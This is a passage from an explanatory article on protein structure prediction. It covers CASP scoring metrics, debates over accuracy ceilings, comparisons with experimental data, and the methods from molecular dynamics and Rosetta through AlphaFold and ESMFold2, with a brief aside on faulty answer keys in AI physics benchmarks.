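How well a program ranks its own models can affect its place in the contest. Each group may submit five models per target and labels one as its first choice. When the assessors ranked groups by first choices alone, the AlphaFold 3 server rose to second place. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* attributes the rise mainly to the server's better ranking of its models.

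### Scores for complexes

A program can predict every chain of a complex correctly and still join them in the wrong place. Assessors therefore look at the interface, where the chains touch. CASP's interface contact similarity score (ICS) compares two lists of contacts, meaning pairs of residues from different chains that lie close together. Precision is the share of predicted contacts that are real, and recall is the share of real contacts that the model contains. ICS combines them in a formula that statisticians call F1:

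ICS = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a real interface has 40 contacts and a model has 50, of which 30 are correct. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and ICS is 0.67. Pressing the chains together so that everything touches doesn't produce a high ICS, because the false contacts lower precision. Including only a few safe contacts doesn't either, because recall is then low. However, ICS doesn't measure the parts of the chains away from the interface, and in a complex with several interfaces the largest can dominate the result.

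DockQ comes from CAPRI, a sister test to CASP that concentrates on complexes. CAPRI's assessors used three measurements to sort models into four classes: incorrect, acceptable, medium and high quality. Basu and Wallner (2016), in *DockQ*, combined the three into one number between 0 and 1:

DockQ = {F<sub>nat</sub> + 1/[1 + (LRMS/8.5)²] + 1/[1 + (iRMS/1.5)²]} / 3

F<sub>nat</sub> is the share of real contacts that the model reproduces. LRMS is the RMSD of the shorter chain after superposing the longer one. iRMS is the RMSD of the backbone around the interface. A model that reproduces half of the contacts, with an LRMS of 8.5 Å and an iRMS of 1.5 Å, scores exactly 0.5.

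Basu and Wallner chose the constants 8.5 and 1.5 so that DockQ would match CAPRI's classes as closely as possible on about 56,000 models. The resulting cutoffs between classes were DockQ scores of 0.23, 0.49 and 0.80. On a separate set of models, most of the remaining disagreements were borderline cases. Models rated medium by CAPRI and high by DockQ had an average iRMS of 1.05 Å, while those rated high by CAPRI and medium by DockQ averaged 0.93 Å. CAPRI's cutoff between the two classes was 1.0 Å, so models whose iRMS differed by only about 0.1 Å received different labels. Basu and Wallner took this as an argument for a continuous score.

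DockQ's LRMS term covers both chains in full. Studer and colleagues point out that a mistake far from the interface can therefore spoil the superposition or inflate the RMSD, even if the program has predicted the interface well.

Confidence estimates were less reliable for complexes in CASP16. One task was to pick the model with the most accurate interface among those contestants had submitted. A simple consensus method, which favours the model most like all the others, typically chose one that scored about 0.1 below the best on a contact-based scale from 0 to 1. The best contestant did slightly worse. The loss for single chains was only 0.02, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the scores and sets of models were different. The consensus method also needs hundreds of models, which few users have.

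AlphaFold 2's confidence scores were still useful in some cases. *MassiveFold Data for CASP16‐CAPRI* reports that for 17 hard interfaces, the five models with the highest confidence scores in the large pool were better than the best models from a standard run. There was no such advantage for easy interfaces. For the hardest group, neither approach consistently produced acceptable models, so better selection would have helped little.

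### Why CASP ranks groups by z-scores

To rank its contestants, CASP has to combine results from targets of very different difficulty. A GDT_TS of 60 might be the best result on one protein and the worst on another. The organisers therefore convert each result into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it beats the average for that target:

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

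CASP's *TS Analysis* describes the 2020 procedure. The organisers calculate z-scores for all the first-choice models of a target and set aside any below −2. They recalculate the average and standard deviation without these models, so that a few very bad ones don't make the rest look good. They then raise any z-score below a floor of either −2 or 0 to that floor, which limits how much one bad prediction can lower a group's total. That total is the sum of the group's z-scores over all targets.

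AlphaFold 2 finished with 244.0 over 92 domains, and the runner-up with 90.8. AlphaFold 2's total was the same with either floor, so it never scored below the recalculated average. It clearly won, but the totals don't mean that it was 2.7 times as accurate. If the average GDT_TS on a target is 30 and the standard deviation is 10, a model that scores 55 has a z-score of 2.5. If the average is 88 and the standard deviation is 2, so does a model that scores 93. By AlQuraishi's guide, the first model gets little more than the gross shape right, while the second also gets the details right. A z-score also depends on the competition. If every other group had matched AlphaFold 2's models, its z-scores would have been close to zero even with the same accuracy. AlQuraishi left the z-score table out of his post, partly because he found it hard to interpret, and compared GDT_TS target by target instead.

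## Where to set the threshold for success

Judging whether a GDT_TS of 92 counts as success requires a threshold, and people usually justify their choice of threshold in one of three ways. The first is to use the agreement between repeated experiments. If two laboratories determine the structure of the same protein and their results differ by 0.6 Å, it makes little sense to demand that a prediction come closer than that. The second is to ask whether a chemist or crystallographer could do a particular job with the prediction. The third is to keep a number that earlier researchers chose, which at least makes results from different years comparable.

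Repeated experiments also matter because every experimental structure contains some error, so even a perfect prediction would not match it exactly. The measurement ceiling is the highest score that anyone can tell apart from perfection, given the errors in the reference data. Once predictions reach it, a higher score no longer means a more accurate prediction.

### Where the 90 mark came from

In their overview of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain why CASP treats a GDT_TS of about 90 as comparable with experiment. For each round, they plot the best score on every target against the target's difficulty, which depends on how closely it resembles proteins of known structure, and draw a trend line. In earlier rounds, the lines started at about 90 for the easiest targets and fell steeply towards the hard ones. The organisers took 90 to be roughly the highest score that experimental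 errors and artefacts allow. About two-thirds of the 96 units they scored in 2020 exceeded it. For the models in that round, a GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.5 Å, and 80 to about 2.5 Å.

This is a weak argument for a ceiling at 90. Contestants in earlier rounds got their best results by copying from the known structure of a related protein. Related proteins differ slightly in shape, so those scores would have levelled off below 100 even with perfect experiments. The 2020 results also contradict the argument. That year's trend line started at about 95, and the best model for each of the easiest targets scored at least 90. The ceiling for well-measured proteins must therefore be higher than 90, so the mark is a convention with some rough experimental support.

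The support comes partly from differences in data quality. In 2020 the best models agreed less well with lower-resolution X-ray structures, and even less well with structures from cryo-electron microscopy. Experimental error would produce this pattern, but the hardest targets also tended to have the poorest data, so the organisers could not separate the effect of experimental error from that of target difficulty.

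Individual cases are more convincing. Daniel Rigden, one of the assessors, studied seven targets on which the best models were wrong only in small regions. Of the 105 residues in those regions, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their usual position, so the predictions may be closer than the crystal structures to the proteins' shapes in a living cell. For one protein studied by NMR, the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the experimenters' structure did.

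Any fixed threshold also treats small differences in score as exact. *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* points out that assessors report GDT_TS without a margin of error, although proteins are flexible and their atoms have no exact positions. A model that scores 89 may be no worse than one that scores 91.

### The plateau after 2020

The best scores for single chains rose slightly between the 2020 and 2022 rounds and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that this is because predictions for most proteins now agree with experiment about as well as experimental error permits, not because the methods had stalled. They point out that groups still improved by producing fewer bad models, while their best models stayed about as good as before. The share of targets with a model within 1 Å RMSD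 of the experimental structure did not grow either.

A ceiling would produce this pattern, but so could several other things:

- **Shared methods.** Most entrants in 2024 built on some version of AlphaFold, so they may all have got stuck on the same weaknesses.
- **A coarse score.** GDT_TS ignores side chains and gives an error of 0.9 Å the same credit as one of 0.2 Å, so progress in fine detail would not show up.
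- **Different targets.** Each round uses new proteins, and the 2024 round had only 54 scored units. A slightly harder set could hide a real improvement.
- **Large proteins.** Of 21 units whose best score was below 90, all but three came from proteins of at least 500 residues. Experimental error may be greater for large proteins, but the programs may also be worse at them.

Accuracy on one CASP task plateaued for over a decade, well below what later methods achieved. The task was to predict which residues touch each other despite being far apart in the protein chain. Accuracy stayed at around 20% from 2000 to 2014, then reached almost 50% in 2016, after researchers improved the statistics, and about 70% in 2018 with deep learning.

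The most direct way to find out is to measure the ceiling without using predictions. CASP did this in 2024 for a different task, predicting the arrangement of water and ions around an RNA molecule. Two independent cryo-electron microscopy studies had examined the same molecule, so the organisers used the agreement between them to estimate the best possible score. The predictions fell well short of it. For single proteins, organisers could determine each target's structure twice by experiment and calculate the GDT_TS between the two results. If the best predictions scored as high as the second experiment, they would have reached the ceiling.

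The answer may also depend on the part of the structure. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room for improvement in the backbone but say that local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations remain hard to predict. The *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* likewise lists irregular regions and truncated sequences as weaknesses.

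The seventeenth round ended with a conference in Rome in November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in single-chain prediction. A team would come first even if scores had not risen, so the ranking doesn't settle whether the plateau has continued.

### Checking predictions against raw data

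Another test compares predictions with the measurements from which experimenters built their structures. In crystallography, these measurements yield an electron density map, which shows in three dimensions where the crystal's electrons are concentrated. If a prediction and a published structure disagree, the map can often show which is right.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, did this for AlphaFold 2. They started with 215 crystal structures that other researchers had deposited in the Protein Data Bank over six months. They recalculated the density maps without using the deposited structures, and kept the 102 best maps. To measure how much experiments differ, they also compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures in which both molecules had the same sequence but packed differently in the crystal.

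| | Prediction against experiment | Two crystals of the same protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median RMSD of the alpha carbons | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| The same, after correcting for gradual bending and shifted domains | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Median distance between matching alpha carbons | 0.6 Å (where pLDDT is above 90) | 0.3 Å |
| Alpha carbons more than 2 Å apart | 10% (where pLDDT is above 90) | 5% |
| Side chains that differ by more than 1.5 Å | 20% | 6% |
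| Side chains that clearly conflict with the data | 7% | 2% |

Even the most confident parts of a prediction typically differed from experiment by about twice as much as two experiments differed from each other. Much of the gap came from gradual distortion across the whole chain. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average correlation with the density maps was 0.56 for predictions and 0.86 for deposited structures. Terwilliger and colleagues used AlphaFold to help calculate the maps, so any bias should have favoured the predictions. They conclude that predictions do not generally describe the contents of a crystal better than deposited structures.

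AlphaFold 2's predictions may be less accurate for the typical protein than for those in this sample. It had very high confidence in 86% of the sample's residues, compared with 36% across all human proteins. On the other hand, comparing the predictions with pairs of high-resolution structures sets a strict standard, because Terwilliger and colleagues chose the 215 structures for being relatively difficult to determine.

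These results weaken the ceiling argument without refuting it. Terwilliger and colleagues tested a standard AlphaFold 2 prediction for each protein, whereas the CASP organisers looked at the best model any group submitted. Those models could be at the ceiling even if an ordinary prediction is not. To find out, someone would have to compare the best CASP models with density maps in the same way.

The figures for paired crystals also allow a rough check on the 90 mark. About 95% of matching alpha carbons lie within 2 Å of each other, and at least half lie within 1 Å. Under the GDT_TS formula, one crystal structure judged against another would therefore score between about 84 and 97, so 90 and 95 are both reasonable marks.

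### When the reference is wrong

Predictions have sometimes exposed mistakes in experimental structures. In the 2020 round, a model helped correct an error in how experimenters had matched a protein's sequence to its structure. The correction depended on which of two proline residues had taken the "cis" form, which only about one proline in 15 adopts. The model had the correct one in that form. In 2024, an assessor compared predictions and experimental structures with the cryo-electron microscopy maps and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures.

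*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The graders first thought it had got several more wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected these, all of Astra's disputed answers turned out to be right.

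A faulty answer key can also keep scores below a model's real ability. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check answers that graders had marked wrong on several tests. On three tests drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 failures they checked were due to a faulty question, reference answer or grading. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, the published score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, was 32%. The physicists worked out their own solutions to 56 of the 70 problems, and the model scored 83% on these with the questions unchanged. Most of the failures in the published score came from the grading.

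This kind of correction can be biased. People tend to recheck the reference when a strong system disagrees with it, but rarely when the two agree. If both are wrong in the same way, nobody notices, so the corrections nearly always raise the system's score. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would give a fairer estimate. In structural biology, a disagreement is only a reason to look at the data again, since Terwilliger and colleagues found that the experimental structure usually fits the data better than the predicted one.

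### What different users need

Some jobs don't need the highest possible accuracy. *AlphaFold two years on* describes many cases in which AlphaFold's predictions were accurate enough for crystallographers to use as starting guesses, including some in which every guess from the Protein Data Bank had failed. A biologist comparing distantly related proteins can also tolerate an error of 1 Å, because their structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å. Drug design requires greater accuracy.

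The 2024 round of CASP tested predictions of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, lined up the predicted and experimental binding pockets, then calculated the RMSD between the predicted and experimental positions of the molecule's atoms. They counted an RMSD of 2.5 Å or less, the customary cutoff in the field, as a success. But a carbon–carbon bond is about 1.5 Å long, so a prediction can pass with many of the molecule's atoms more than a bond length out of place.

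Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that 2.5 Å is accurate enough for a chemist deciding which compound to make next, and suggest that 1 Å is more realistic. The assessors ran AlphaFold 3 themselves for comparison, and its median error was just over 1 Å, so about half of its predictions met the stricter threshold. Many of the rest would have passed at 2.5 Å, but some were so inaccurate that they raised the average error to nearly 2 Å. The 1 Å threshold suits this use better, although it is based on the organisers' judgment of what chemists want, not on a study of which errors lead chemists to choose the wrong compound.

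Stephen Curry's demand for 0.3 Å is stricter still. In the paired crystals, the median distance between matching alpha carbons was 0.3 Å, so about half of these atoms in one experimental structure would fail his test when judged against the other. Repeated experiments therefore don't meet a 0.3 Å requirement for every atom in a protein.

Curry's standard makes more sense for the shape of a single pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues also compared distances within each structure. For alpha carbons 4 to 8 Å apart, predictions typically differed from experiments by only about 0.1 Å, and the paired crystals differed from each other by about the same amount. So the predicted backbone usually meets Curry's standard locally, even when the whole chain doesn't. However, side chains line the pocket and make much of the contact with a drug, and 7% of the predicted side chains clearly conflicted with the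 data. The share was the same among residues that the experimenters had discussed specifically in their papers. Curry was therefore right to be cautious about drug design, even though 0.3 Å is too strict a test for the whole structure.

### Chemical accuracy

Chemists have a well-known threshold for energies as well as for distances. They say that a calculation has "chemical accuracy" if its error is no more than 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). The reason is that small errors in energy cause large errors in the quantities chemists care about. The strength with which a drug binds to a protein depends exponentially on the binding energy:

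error factor = e<sup>(energy error)/RT</sup>

Here R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, and RT is about 0.6 kcal/mol at room temperature. An error of 1 kcal/mol therefore changes the predicted binding strength by a factor of about 5, and an error of 2 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of about 30.

Whether an error factor of 5 is acceptable depends on the decision a chemist has to make. The compounds that CASP used for autotaxin, one of the proteins in the 2024 test, varied in binding strength by a factor of 10,000. A method with that error could easily separate the strongest from the weakest, but could not reliably choose between two that differed by a factor of 2.

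Experimental error also limits this comparison. Gilson and colleagues assumed that measured binding strengths could be off by a factor of about 3, or 0.66 kcal/mol, and calculated how well a perfect method would do. They added random errors of that size to the measurements 1,000 times and compared each altered ranking of the compounds with the original using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The altered rankings scored about 0.73 on average, and the best entry in CASP scored 0.42. If no compounds tie, the best entry put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 86% for a perfect method.

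Measurement error of the assumed size therefore can't explain the shortfall. Errors in the predicted positions of the molecules can't explain it either, because contestants did no better in a second stage, when the organisers gave them the experimental structures.

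## From simulating physics to learning from data

Errors in energy also held back the oldest approach to structure prediction. If Anfinsen was right that a protein settles into its state of lowest free energy, a computer should be able to find the structure by simulating the forces between atoms, without using related sequences or known structures. With enough computing power, this works for some small proteins. But the programs that came to dominate CASP replaced more and more of the physics with patterns learned from data.

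### Molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics follows the motion of every atom in a protein, and usually in the water around it. Its input is a starting position for each atom and a force field, which is a formula for the energy of any arrangement of the atoms. A typical force field has the form

E = Σ k<sub>b</sub>(b − b<sub>0</sub>)² + Σ k<sub>θ</sub>(θ − θ<sub>0</sub>)² + Σ k<sub>φ</sub>[1 + cos(nφ − δ)] + Σ {4ε[(σ/r)<sup>12</sup> − (σ/r)<sup>6</sup>] + q<sub>i</sub>q<sub>j</sub>/(4πε<sub>0</sub>r)}

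The first two sums treat bonds and the angles between them as springs, so the energy rises when a bond length b or an angle θ departs from its preferred value. The third covers rotation about a bond by an angle φ. The last covers pairs of unbonded atoms a distance r apart. Its bracketed term makes atoms repel each other when very close and attract weakly slightly further apart, and its final term accounts for the electrical force between their charges. Researchers fit the remaining constants to experiments and quantum-mechanical calculations.

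The program works out the force on each atom from the way the energy changes as the atom moves. It divides the force by the atom's mass to get an acceleration, moves all the atoms for a very short time, and starts again. The output is a film of the molecule. Each step has to be short because the fastest vibrations, in bonds to hydrogen, take only about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). With a common step of 2 femtoseconds, one millisecond takes

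10<sup>−3</sup> s ÷ (2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> s) = 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> steps

A computer running 1,000 steps a second would need about 16 years to run the simulation. A thousand computers couldn't each run a thousandth of the steps at the same time, because every step starts from the positions the previous one produced. Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues (2010), in *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*, noted that simulations had been too short to cover many biologically important changes of shape.

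D. E. Shaw Research in New York had built a supercomputer called Anton, with chips designed for this one calculation. In 2011 Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues at the company published *How fast-folding proteins fold*, which reported Anton simulations lasting between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond. They simulated 12 small proteins, of 10 to 80 residues, using the same force field for all of them. The chains folded spontaneously and repeatedly into the structures that experimenters had found.

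The simulations also showed how the proteins folded, which no later predictor does. The backbone took on roughly its final layout early. In most of the proteins, Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues saw one dominant folding route, in which the parts that formed most readily in the unfolded chain tended to appear first.

This is strong evidence that a force field can contain enough physics to find a protein's structure. But the team had picked proteins that fold unusually fast. Simulating a protein that takes a second to fold would require about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> steps to see it fold once. The choice of force field also mattered, because a small systematic error can make the wrong shape appear most stable. A folded protein is typically only 5 to 15 kcal/mol more stable than the unfolded chain, while its calculated energy is the sum of many thousands of terms. In a Cambridge talk, *How fast folding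 proteins fold* (2011), Lindorff-Larsen explained that the team had compared several force fields with experimental data and selected one of the most accurate.

Jumper and colleagues attribute the approach's poor record on larger proteins to the amount of computation simulation requires, the difficulty of modelling the physics accurately and the way a protein's stability depends on its surroundings. John Jumper had direct experience of these problems, as he was one of Shaw's co-authors on the 2010 paper before he led the work on AlphaFold 2.

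### Rosetta and fragments of known structures

Rosetta, which David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington began developing in the 1990s, made the search cheaper by borrowing pieces of known structures. Its input is the target's sequence and a library of short fragments, usually three or nine residues long, from proteins whose sequence resembles the target's over that stretch. The program starts from a fully extended chain and then does the following:

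1. It picks a position at random and gives the backbone there the angles of one of the fragments.
2. It calculates an energy score for the new shape.
3. If the score has fallen, it keeps the change. If the score has risen by ΔE, it keeps the change with probability e<sup>−ΔE/T</sup>, where T sets how tolerant the search is.
4. It repeats this many thousands of times, then starts again to make another candidate.

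Step 3 sometimes accepts a worse shape so that the search can escape a shape that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The output is a large set of candidate structures, called decoys. A user picks from them by energy or looks for a shape that recurs often.

Rosetta worked best on proteins of up to about 100 residues. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, give two reasons why such methods are limited. An energy function that is fast enough to calculate is hard to make accurate, and even a perfect one would leave an astronomical number of shapes to search. Fragments narrow the search by restricting each stretch of chain to local shapes found in real proteins, but the combinations still multiply as the chain gets longer.

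Rosetta already relied on data as well as physics, since its energy score combines physical terms with statistics from known structures. The review *Protein folding* goes further and groups Rosetta with the evolutionary and AI methods that followed it, because they all rely on recognising patterns rather than on a thermodynamic theory of folding.

### Contacts inferred from evolution

Related sequences offered a way to shrink the search much further. Suppose a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one. A mutation that makes the first residue negative pushes the two apart and may damage the protein, but a later mutation that makes the second positive can repair the damage. Over millions of years, residues that touch therefore tend to change together, and these changes show up in a multiple sequence alignment.

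Simple correlations can mislead, however. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. To separate direct links from indirect ones, researchers borrowed the Potts model from the physics of magnets. It gives every possible sequence a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, …, a<sub>L</sub> a probability

P = (1/Z) exp[Σ h<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) + Σ J<sub>ij</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>)]

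Here h<sub>i</sub> reflects how well an amino acid suits position i by itself, J<sub>ij</sub> reflects how well two amino acids suit positions i and j together, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A program adjusts h and J until the model reproduces how often each amino acid, and each pair, occurs in the alignment. Strong couplings for A–B and B–C are enough to produce the correlation between A and C, so the coupling for A–C can stay near zero. The program then treats the most strongly coupled pairs of positions as contacts.

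Debora Marks, Chris Sander and colleagues turned such couplings into structures for 15 proteins in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (2011). They converted the contacts into limits on distances, built shapes that fit those limits, and refined the shapes with a short molecular dynamics run. The calculation took less than an hour on a laptop. The results differed from the experimental structures by 2.7 to 4.8 Å over at least two-thirds of each protein, which is accurate enough to show the overall fold but not the details.

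The method needs a large family of sequences. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, and each pair has 400 possible combinations of amino acids, so the model has about two million couplings to estimate. A few dozen sequences aren't enough to determine them.

### AlphaFold 1

DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which won the 2018 round of CASP, still used evolutionary couplings but interpreted them with a neural network. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program tunes on examples with known answers. AlphaFold 1 used a convolutional network, a type engineers had developed for images. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* lists the network's inputs as the protein's sequence and statistics from the alignment. Jumper and colleagues liken the approach to converting one image, a grid of couplings, into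 another, a grid of distances.

For each pair of residues, the network produced a probability for every range of distances, where earlier methods had mostly predicted only whether two residues touch. DeepMind turned these probabilities into a cost for any proposed shape:

V = −Σ ln p<sub>ij</sub>(d<sub>ij</sub>)

If the network gave two residues a 0.5 probability of being about 8 Å apart and a 0.05 probability of being about 12 Å apart, a shape that put them 8 Å apart would get a penalty of 0.7 for that pair, and one that put them 12 Å apart would get 3.0. A separate program then adjusted the backbone angles in whichever direction lowered the total penalty, which included extra terms to stop atoms from overlapping. Because the penalty usually fell smoothly towards a good shape, the program didn't need Rosetta's long random search.

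DeepMind trained the network to predict distances, so it could not learn from errors that arose when the second program turned those distances into a structure. The predicted distances also might not fit together in three dimensions.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 closed the gap with a single network that takes sequences as input and outputs atomic coordinates. It works on two arrays. The alignment array has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue, and the pair array has a cell for every pair of residues. For a 100-residue protein and 500 related sequences, the arrays are 500 by 100 and 100 by 100. Each cell contains a list of numbers, which the network updates through 48 successive blocks that Jumper and colleagues call the Evoformer.

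Many of the updates use attention, a calculation that lets each cell draw on the most relevant others. From each cell's numbers, the network computes three new lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. For cell i it then calculates

s<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub>/√c + b<sub>ij</sub>,  w<sub>ij</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>ij</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>m</sub> e<sup>s<sub>im</sub></sup>,  new value = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>

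where c is the length of the lists and b is an optional adjustment. If three cells have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the new value is mostly that of the first. Training determines how the network computes q, k and v, and so which residues influence which.

The network uses each array to update the other. When it updates a row of the alignment array, it takes the adjustment b from the pair array, so two residues that seem to be close can influence each other more. It also combines each pair of columns in the alignment array, sums the result over all the sequences and adds it to the pair array. This resembles counting how often two positions change together, as in a Potts model, but the network can revise the comparison in every block as its representation of the protein improves.

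The pair array also has to describe something that can exist in three dimensions. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. Jumper and colleagues therefore designed the network to update the cell for A–C using the cells for A–B and B–C, for every possible B. This design doesn't enforce the limit on distances, but it makes the limit easy for the network to learn.

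A second stage, the structure module, builds the shape. It represents the backbone of each residue as a small rigid triangle that can move and turn independently. All the triangles start at the same point with the same orientation. The module then repeatedly shifts and rotates each one, using the pair array and another form of attention that accounts for positions in space. During this process, neighbouring residues may sit where no chemical bond could join them. Allowing these temporary breaks lets the network correct every part of the structure at once. If the chain had to stay intact, bending one joint would swing everything beyond it. Small additional networks calculate the side-chain angles and the pLDDT confidence score.

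AlphaFold 2 uses the kind of physics behind Anton's simulations only in a final cleanup step, where a conventional force field corrects the shape of the bonds. This removes chemically impossible details, but Jumper and colleagues found that it does not improve the GDT or lDDT score.

The program then feeds its output back into the network and runs it again, which the CASP version does three times. DeepMind calls this recycling. Some proteins need the repetition more than others. For a bacterial transport protein called LmrP, the network found the correct structure of both domains within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the parts several times and needed nearly its full depth to reach the answer.

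Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. AlphaFold 2's main one is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). The training program slides and turns the predicted structure until one residue's triangle lies exactly on its true position, and measures how far every atom is from where it should be. It does the same for each of the other residues and averages all the distances:

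FAPE = average over residues k and atoms i of min(d<sub>ki</sub>, 10 Å)

For a protein with 100 residues and 800 atoms, FAPE uses 80,000 distances. Each is capped at 10 Å, so a few badly misplaced parts don't dominate the score as they do in RMSD. FAPE is low only if the surroundings of each residue look right from that residue's own position, which is what matters for the contacts between side chains. FAPE also penalises a mirror image, which would get a perfect lDDT.

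Further losses train the network to predict distances and its own accuracy. Another trains it to fill in residues hidden in the alignment, which teaches it how positions vary together without a built-in formula for correlation.

The trained network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues, and about two hours for one of 2,500. These times are for runs without an optional averaging step that DeepMind later dropped, and they exclude the database search. Besides the network's dependence on alignments, the other substantial weakness that Jumper and colleagues report is much lower accuracy for chains that get their shape mostly from contact with different chains.

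### AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It also predicts the structures of complexes that proteins form with DNA, RNA and potential drugs, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*. AlphaFold 2's structure module represents each residue as a triangle, which doesn't suit drug molecules because they have no residues. DeepMind replaced the module with a diffusion model that works directly on the coordinates of individual atoms. It also made the new system process the alignment less.

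Engineers train a diffusion model by shifting every atom in a known structure by a random amount and teaching the model to recover the original positions. They do this with shifts of many sizes. To make a prediction, the model starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise gradually, settling the general layout before the fine detail.

This changes the prediction when more than one structure is plausible. Suppose a side chain could point left or right with equal probability. A network trained to minimise its average error tends to put the atoms in between, where they never are. A diffusion model puts them on one side, and may put them on the other if it runs again from a different random start. But the variety among its predictions doesn't reliably show how often a real protein takes each shape. A diffusion model can also predict an ordered structure for a region that has none.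 DeepMind reduced this problem by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions, which show such regions as loose ribbons, to the training data.

ESMFold2, a more recent program from the non-profit research institute Biohub, addresses the need for alignments. It builds on ESMC, a protein language model trained only on sequences, about 2.8 billion of them, by filling in missing residues. ESMFold2 converts ESMC's internal description of a sequence into atomic coordinates. *Biological Molecules as Language* reports that ESMFold2 refines AlphaFold 3's design and approaches its performance. Biohub has used it to produce an atlas of more than a billion predicted structures, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*.

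A protein language model can make predictions without looking up related proteins, but it still benefits from having been trained on them. ESMC's predecessor, ESM-2, was more accurate on proteins with many similar sequences in its training data. If it had learned the physics of folding, the number of similar sequences should not have mattered.

### Have these models learned any physics?

Roney and Ovchinnikov argue that AlphaFold 2 has learned something like an energy function and needs the alignment mainly to guide its search. To test the learned function separately from the search, they gave AlphaFold 2 a sequence with no alignment and a candidate structure as a template. They hid the candidate's sequence and most of its side-chain atoms so that the program could not match one sequence to the other. They then scored each candidate by multiplying three numbers: pLDDT, the program's estimate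 of its own TM-score, and the TM-score between the candidate and the program's output structure. If AlphaFold 2 can assess how well a sequence fits a structure, the most accurate candidates should score highest.

They tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of Rosetta decoys. They compared it with several methods, including DeepAccNet, a neural network built specifically to estimate the accuracy of protein models.

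| Method | Rank correlation with true accuracy | Average TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 without an alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta's energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

When AlphaFold 2 had to predict the same proteins without an alignment or a candidate structure, its average TM-score was only 0.408, so it could recognise good structures that it could not find. Roney and Ovchinnikov widened the search by linking two copies of the network, so that one generated structures and the other evaluated them. This substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins.

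To check that AlphaFold 2 was not relying on having seen the correct structures in training, Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on models that automatic servers had submitted to CASP in 2020, for proteins that were not public when DeepMind assembled its training data. AlphaFold 2 picked better models than any method that had entered that part of the contest. Roney and Ovchinnikov also ran the program in reverse, looking for a sequence to suit a given backbone, and recovered 29% of the natural residues, compared with about 5% for random guessing among twenty amino acids. The program must therefore have learned a connection between sequence and shape, and not only what proteins look like in general.

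But their conclusion is narrower than the word "energy" suggests. They define it as any function that has its best value near the true structure and roughly tracks how likely a shape is, and say they do not mean thermodynamic free energy. An expert who had studied every structure in the Protein Data Bank might learn to judge shapes this way without knowing any physics.

The main evidence against learned physics comes from Outeiral and colleagues, who found that chain length is a better predictor of how a protein folds than the programs' intermediate drafts. In their largest test, the task was to predict whether each of 170 proteins folds in a single step or through an intermediate stage. After allowing for the sizes of the two groups, predictions from AlphaFold 2's drafts were right about 61% of the time, and predictions from chain length alone about 66%. Nine proteins had intermediate stages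 that were known in more detail, and for seven of them AlphaFold 2's drafts had little in common with those stages. Even in the best programs, around a third of the drafts contained atoms that overlapped impossibly.

Poor drafts are only weak evidence about what the network has learned. Outeiral and colleagues had only one series of drafts per protein from AlphaFold 2. They also concede that the distinction between folding in one step and in several is imprecise, and that the measurements depend on conditions such as temperature and acidity. More fundamentally, AlphaFold 2's training does not reward realistic intermediate stages, so the network could have learned a good deal about stable structures and still produce unrealistic drafts.

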